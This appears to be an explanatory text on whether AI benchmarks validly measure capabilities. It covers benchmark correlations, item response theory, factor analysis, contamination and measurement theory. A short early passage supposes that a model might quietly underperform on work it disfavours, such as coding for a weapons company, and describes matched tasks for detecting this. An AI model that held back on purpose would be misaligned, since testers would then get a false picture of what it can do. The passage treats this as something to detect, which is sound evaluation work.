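Replacing a test once models pass it makes sense if the aim is to find what people can still do better, a gap the foundation describes as a moving target. Replacing tests is less suitable for measuring how intelligent a model is, because a model could score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 5 per cent on its successor without becoming less intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave a similar warning about IQ questions chosen because programs fail them.

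### If a model held back

The harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by accident. In principle, a model could also perform below its ability on some kinds of work without reporting it, and a tester might not notice.

One way to check would be to give the model matched tasks that differ only in how they describe the work. Suppose a model completes 40 out of 100 coding tasks when told the code is for a weapons company, and 60 out of 100 when told it is for a hospital.

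Since the tasks are matched, the difference in scores would be good evidence of a gap between performance and competence. A tester who used only the weapons version would underestimate the model's coding ability by at least a third. But the comparison reveals this gap only if the model does better under one of the descriptions. If it held back equally under both, the scores would match and both would be too low.

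## Statistical studies across many benchmarks

Giving one model matched tasks can reveal a fault in a single test. Researchers compare the scores of many models on many tests to find out whether several tests measure the same trait, or whether a distinct trait exists.

### Four benchmarks with two labels

Suppose a tester ranks 50 models on two benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and two labelled "knowledge". This invented table gives the correlations between the rankings:

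| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B | Knowledge A | Knowledge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning A | – | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning B | 0.85 | – | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge A | 0.83 | 0.83 | – | 0.85 |
| Knowledge B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

The two reasoning benchmarks agree closely, but each agrees almost as closely with the knowledge benchmarks. Squaring the correlations shows that the ranking on Reasoning A accounts for about 72 per cent of the variation in Reasoning B and 69 per cent of the variation in Knowledge A. Another reasoning benchmark would therefore predict a model's performance on Reasoning B only slightly better than a knowledge benchmark would, so the labels carry little information.

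Reasoning and knowledge could still be different traits, because a strong general ability could hide the difference between them. Suppose general ability alone produces the 0.83 correlation between traits. Then 17 per cent of the variation in each ranking has some other source, and the extra 0.02 within a trait implies a correlation of 0.02 / 0.17, or about 0.12, between the remaining parts of the two reasoning rankings. If the correlation within a trait had been 0.90, the same calculation would give 0.07 / 0.17, or about 0.41, so a gap that looks small in the table can reflect a moderately strong link.

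### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with real data in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 were meant to measure capabilities and 39 to measure aspects of safety, such as refusing harmful requests.

The researchers grouped benchmarks by trait, based on how each benchmark's designers described its purpose. They used HELM's category where that earlier large benchmark study had assigned one, and grouped the rest themselves. For example, one benchmark's designers wrote of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's of a "content safety dataset", and the researchers put both benchmarks under "safety detection". This produced four capability traits (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety traits, whose labels are broad because the designers'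 descriptions often are.

The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models answered in the expected format. One of these, bAbI, instructed models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a route with two steps, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction could not get them right. Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

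Labels mattered even less among the remaining capability benchmarks than in the invented table. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other categories, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. The result was almost the same for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The newest models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, so the study does not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

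Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used a formula from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and university entrance tests:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted which of the answers they had set aside were correct. They scored each version by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with separate values of θ should predict better.

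| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both from the same safety trait | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Estimating separate abilities for two benchmarks helped less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge than when both tested reasoning. This is fairly strong evidence that these benchmarks don't measure two distinct traits. It is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the reasoning label covered tasks as different as school mathematics, law exam questions and matching database entries. Such a mixed group could fail to show a shared trait even if some of its benchmarks measured a real one. Desai and colleagues also didn't control for general ability, a limitation they acknowledge and leave to future work.

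Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label often correlated weakly or even negatively, particularly for refusal, safety detection and bias. A word like "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together, so the researchers don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But a developer who reports a good result on one bias benchmark has given little evidence of how the model would do on the others.

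Refusal and over-refusal were the most clearly distinguishable pair of traits in the data. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. A program that refused every request would score highest on refusal and lowest on over-refusal. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −.42.

### Method effects

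Campbell and Fiske warned that two tests may agree because they use the same method rather than because they measure the same trait. Desai and colleagues found an example in tests of bias. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72 between the correlations. If these tests measure racial bias and gender bias, two different tests of gender bias should agree better than one test's scores for gender and for race.

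The researchers also compared how well a shared trait and a shared scoring method predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Scoring method was the better predictor. When they grouped the scoring methods into only two categories, scoring by a language model and all others, sharing a trait no longer predicted a higher correlation.

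This second result is less decisive than it sounds, because the marking method and the trait are hard to separate. In this group, every benchmark marked by a language model tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark is marked any other way. That exception, a multiple-choice test, did behave more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

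Correlations can also suggest that a benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Of the bias benchmarks on their list, only BBQ accuracy appeared in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could raise a model's score on such a test by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased.

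### Latent factors and model size

Instead of comparing correlations one pair at a time, statisticians can look for a few hidden quantities that would explain them all. They call these latent factors. In the simplest version, each score is a weighted sum of a model's factors plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is the list of its factors, L contains the weights (called loadings) and e contains the errors. If there is one factor and all the variables are on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software works backwards from the correlations to find loadings that would produce them. The researcher then names each factor after the tests that load on it most heavily, so a name like "reasoning" is the researcher's interpretation.

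Kearns describes two early studies. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models and called them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found an average correlation of .73 between tests. They called one dominant factor an "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

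Kearns suspected that such factors mostly reflect a model's size, measured by its number of parameters. Larger models do better on nearly everything, which would make all the tests correlate. Across 4,395 openly available models, he found an average correlation of .64 between scores on 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. After he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation fell to .48, so size explains some of the agreement but leaves a good deal unexplained.

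An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests shared. Model size predicted about 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then fitted what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences abilities, which in turn influence scores. This analysis gave three main factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. He concludes that size had produced the illusion of a general factor.

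His own results cast doubt on that explanation. The new model also rescaled the scores, because they level off near chance and near 100 per cent. When he rescaled them without adding size, he got nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The rescaling, rather than the addition of size, therefore seems to have split the factor. The structured model did fit better for its complexity. It also had a lower average error than a rival method in predicting scores on unseen tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but that difference could easily be due to chance (P = .637).

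A factor that closely tracks model size may still be an ability. Among children aged four to twelve, vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, and a factor analysis of their scores would find a factor that tracks age, even though the older children's abilities are real. But the correlation between the two tests would be poor evidence that vocabulary and arithmetic draw on one ability, because growing up could improve them separately. Similarly, larger models being better at both sarcasm and logic is poor evidence that the two draw on one ability.

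### Structural and predictive tests that disagree

Developers often don't publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release date instead. He studied a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, such as handling a bank's customers. Buyers and regulators look at such scores, so it matters whether they measure anything beyond general ability. Only 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some were the same model at different reasoning-effort settings. Zhu fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

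For his structural test, he checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. He compared the real scores with same-shaped tables of random numbers, and kept a factor only if it explained more variation than the corresponding factor in nearly all the random tables. The first factor easily passed. After he adjusted the scores for release date, the second reached 0.91, below the 1.57 it needed. By this rule there was only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

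He tested whether several factors predict an economic score better than one general index does. He set aside each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factors. The average explained 77.1 per cent of the variation and the three factors explained 80.8 per cent. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval ran from 1.9 to 5.5 points.

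The structural test therefore supports one ability, while the predictive test supports several. Zhu explains that with 96 entries, a second factor has to be large to stand out from random numbers, whereas a small improvement in prediction is enough to pass the predictive test. He recommends that designers of new benchmarks run both tests and say which one their benchmark passed.

The disagreement is weak evidence that the economic benchmarks measure a separate trait. Three factors also improved the predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. This suggests that the whole set has more than one dimension, but it doesn't link any of them to economic work in particular. When Zhu set aside one economic benchmark, he kept the other three as predictors, and he notes that setting aside all four would have been a sharper test. The advantage of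 three factors also reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the economic scores less well.

Release date predicted about half of the differences between models on the main factor. A leaderboard of models released months apart therefore partly ranks them by how new they are, and Zhu advises buyers to compare models from the same period. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. However, there were so few models that the interval for this change ran from a rise of 5.3 percentage points to a fall of 32.7.

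### Why scores on different tests rise together

Scores on different benchmarks might be highly correlated because models have a general ability that helps with every test, or because many separate skills all improve with model size.

Scores on different benchmarks may also rise together because developers know which tests attract attention and train their models for them. A model prepared for ten popular tests will tend to do well on all ten. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-Bench, a popular programming test, with effects similar to memorising the answers. If newer models have had more of this preparation, their scores across these tests will rise with release date, just as they would if the models were becoming more able in general.

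These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can partly separate them. If size is responsible, the correlations should shrink among models of equal size. If preparation is responsible, models should do worse on new, unpublished tests of the same traits. If a single general ability is responsible, training a model on one kind of task should improve its performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Testing the last two predictions requires new experiments, because existing scores don't show how a model would perform if it were trained differently.

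No analysis of scores can rule out a mimic that all the models share. If every model were replaced with a table agent that gives the same answers, the correlations, factors and predictions would be unchanged.

This matters even if real models aren't perfect mimics. If a shortcut adds ten points to every model's score on a benchmark, the models' ranking and the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks stay the same. Correlations depend only on differences between models, so they can't be used to detect anything that raises every model's score equally.

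Statistics across benchmarks are more useful for finding faults than for confirming that a benchmark measures the intended trait. The reasoning benchmarks did not correlate much more strongly with each other than with the knowledge benchmarks, so anyone who treats "reasoning" and "knowledge" as separate scores needs some other evidence for the distinction. Even if they had, the reasoning benchmarks might only have shared a shortcut.

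### How benchmark designers support their claims

Many designers offer no such evidence. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that clearly didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

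For 21.8 per cent of the 445 benchmarks, the designers did not define what they were measuring. Others used contested definitions, so about 59 per cent in total lacked an agreed one. Nearly half of the designers presented no evidence of validity, and only 35.2 per cent compared their benchmark with others for similar traits, the minimum needed to show convergent validity.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the judgements were hard to make. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. But even if the true figures differ by several points, a lack of evidence would still be common.

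Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. **Define the trait.** Say what it includes and excludes, and measure any separate components separately.
2. **Measure only that trait.** Check whether other demands, such as a strict answer format, affect the scores. If a reasoning test requires facts about the world, test those facts first.
3. **Choose representative tasks.** An exam that forbids calculators uses convenient numbers, so success on it may not carry over to awkward ones.
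4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused material.** Report what the older dataset did well and badly, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Check whether models could have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions unpublished.
6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Justify the number of questions and report the uncertainty in each score.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Find out whether models fail because they lack the trait or for some unrelated reason.
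8. **Justify the claim of validity.** Explain why these tasks and this scoring method suit the definition, and compare the benchmark with similar ones.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Its designers wrote the questions from scratch and tried to make them varied, but they published all of them. Later researchers wrote similar new questions and found that models did significantly worse on them, probably because the models had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning. In Desai and colleagues' study, GSM8K is one of the benchmarks labelled "reasoning".

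The second, fifth and seventh recommendations are the most useful for exposing shortcuts. A designer could follow the other five and still produce a test that a mimic passes. The seventh has a gap, because analysing errors doesn't show how models reach correct answers. Beger and colleagues found unintended rules behind many correct answers to ARC puzzles, and a designer who studied only the wrong answers would have missed them.

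### Starting from a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, want testers to do more than define the trait. They argue that testers can only infer a capability from a score, never measure it directly, and that the inference depends on a theory of how the capability produces answers. Most AI researchers use such a theory without saying so. By reporting average accuracy, they assume that every question is equally informative and that errors are random and cancel out.

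For language models the second assumption is often false. A model may do consistently better with one phrasing of a question than with another. Each question in a benchmark normally has only one phrasing, and the same few people tend to write all the questions. If their style happens to suit a model, adding more questions won't remove the advantage.

Jo and Wilson describe five theories that psychologists and educational researchers developed for people:

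- **Classical test theory**: a score is the true score plus random error.
- **Item response theory**: the chance of a correct answer depends on ability and on features of the question, such as its difficulty.
- **Cognitive diagnostic models**: each question requires particular skills, and a person either has or lacks each one.
- **Bayesian network models**: some skills also depend on others.
- **Response time models**: the time taken is evidence as well as the answer. For an AI system, the amount of computation might replace time.

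The choice of theory can change the conclusion. Jo and Wilson applied the first four to the same results from seven small, openly available models. One model had equal accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on the task with easier questions. Several models also did badly at recommending films, and the scores alone could not establish which of two explanations was right. Under a cognitive diagnostic model, the explanation was poor social reasoning. Under a Bayesian network that also included knowledge of the world, missing knowledge explained more of the failure, and estimates of the same models' social reasoning were much higher.

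They propose that testers fill in an "evaluation card" with four parts: what a higher score is supposed to mean, whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, which sources of variation the tester allowed for, and whether other plausible theories lead to the same conclusion. Bean and colleagues' first recommendation overlaps with the first part. But a definition alone wouldn't have resolved the disagreement about films, because both teams of designers could have agreed on what social reasoning is and still differed about how much knowledge the task required.

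One objection is that developers mainly need quick, simple scores to see whether a change has helped. Jo and Wilson reply that such scores are legitimate, but that the assumptions behind them matter once people repeat the scores as evidence of progress or safety. Another objection is that testers should focus on predicting results in real use instead of on hidden abilities. Jo and Wilson answer that the two aims complement each other, since a theory makes clear what the score is supposed to predict.

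A theory can also allow explicitly for shortcuts, as cognitive diagnostic models do by including two probabilities for each question. The slip probability is the chance that someone with the required skills gets it wrong, and the guess probability is the chance that someone without them gets it right, whether by luck or by a shortcut. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill, and sets the slip probability at 0.1 and the guess probability at 0.25, the chance of picking the right answer at random from four options. After one right answer, the probability that the model has the skill is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.25), or about 78 per cent. After five right answers in a row, it is 99.8 per cent.

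But if a shortcut gives the right answer nine times in ten, the guess probability is 0.9. The probability that the test-taker has the skill is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 per cent, however many right answers it gives. Statisticians usually estimate the guess probability from many test-takers' results, but if all of them use the shortcut, their results look the same as if they had the skill. The tester has to estimate the guess probability another way, for example by running simple programs that lack the skill, such as the do-nothing agent, or by changing the questions so that the suspected shortcut no longer works.
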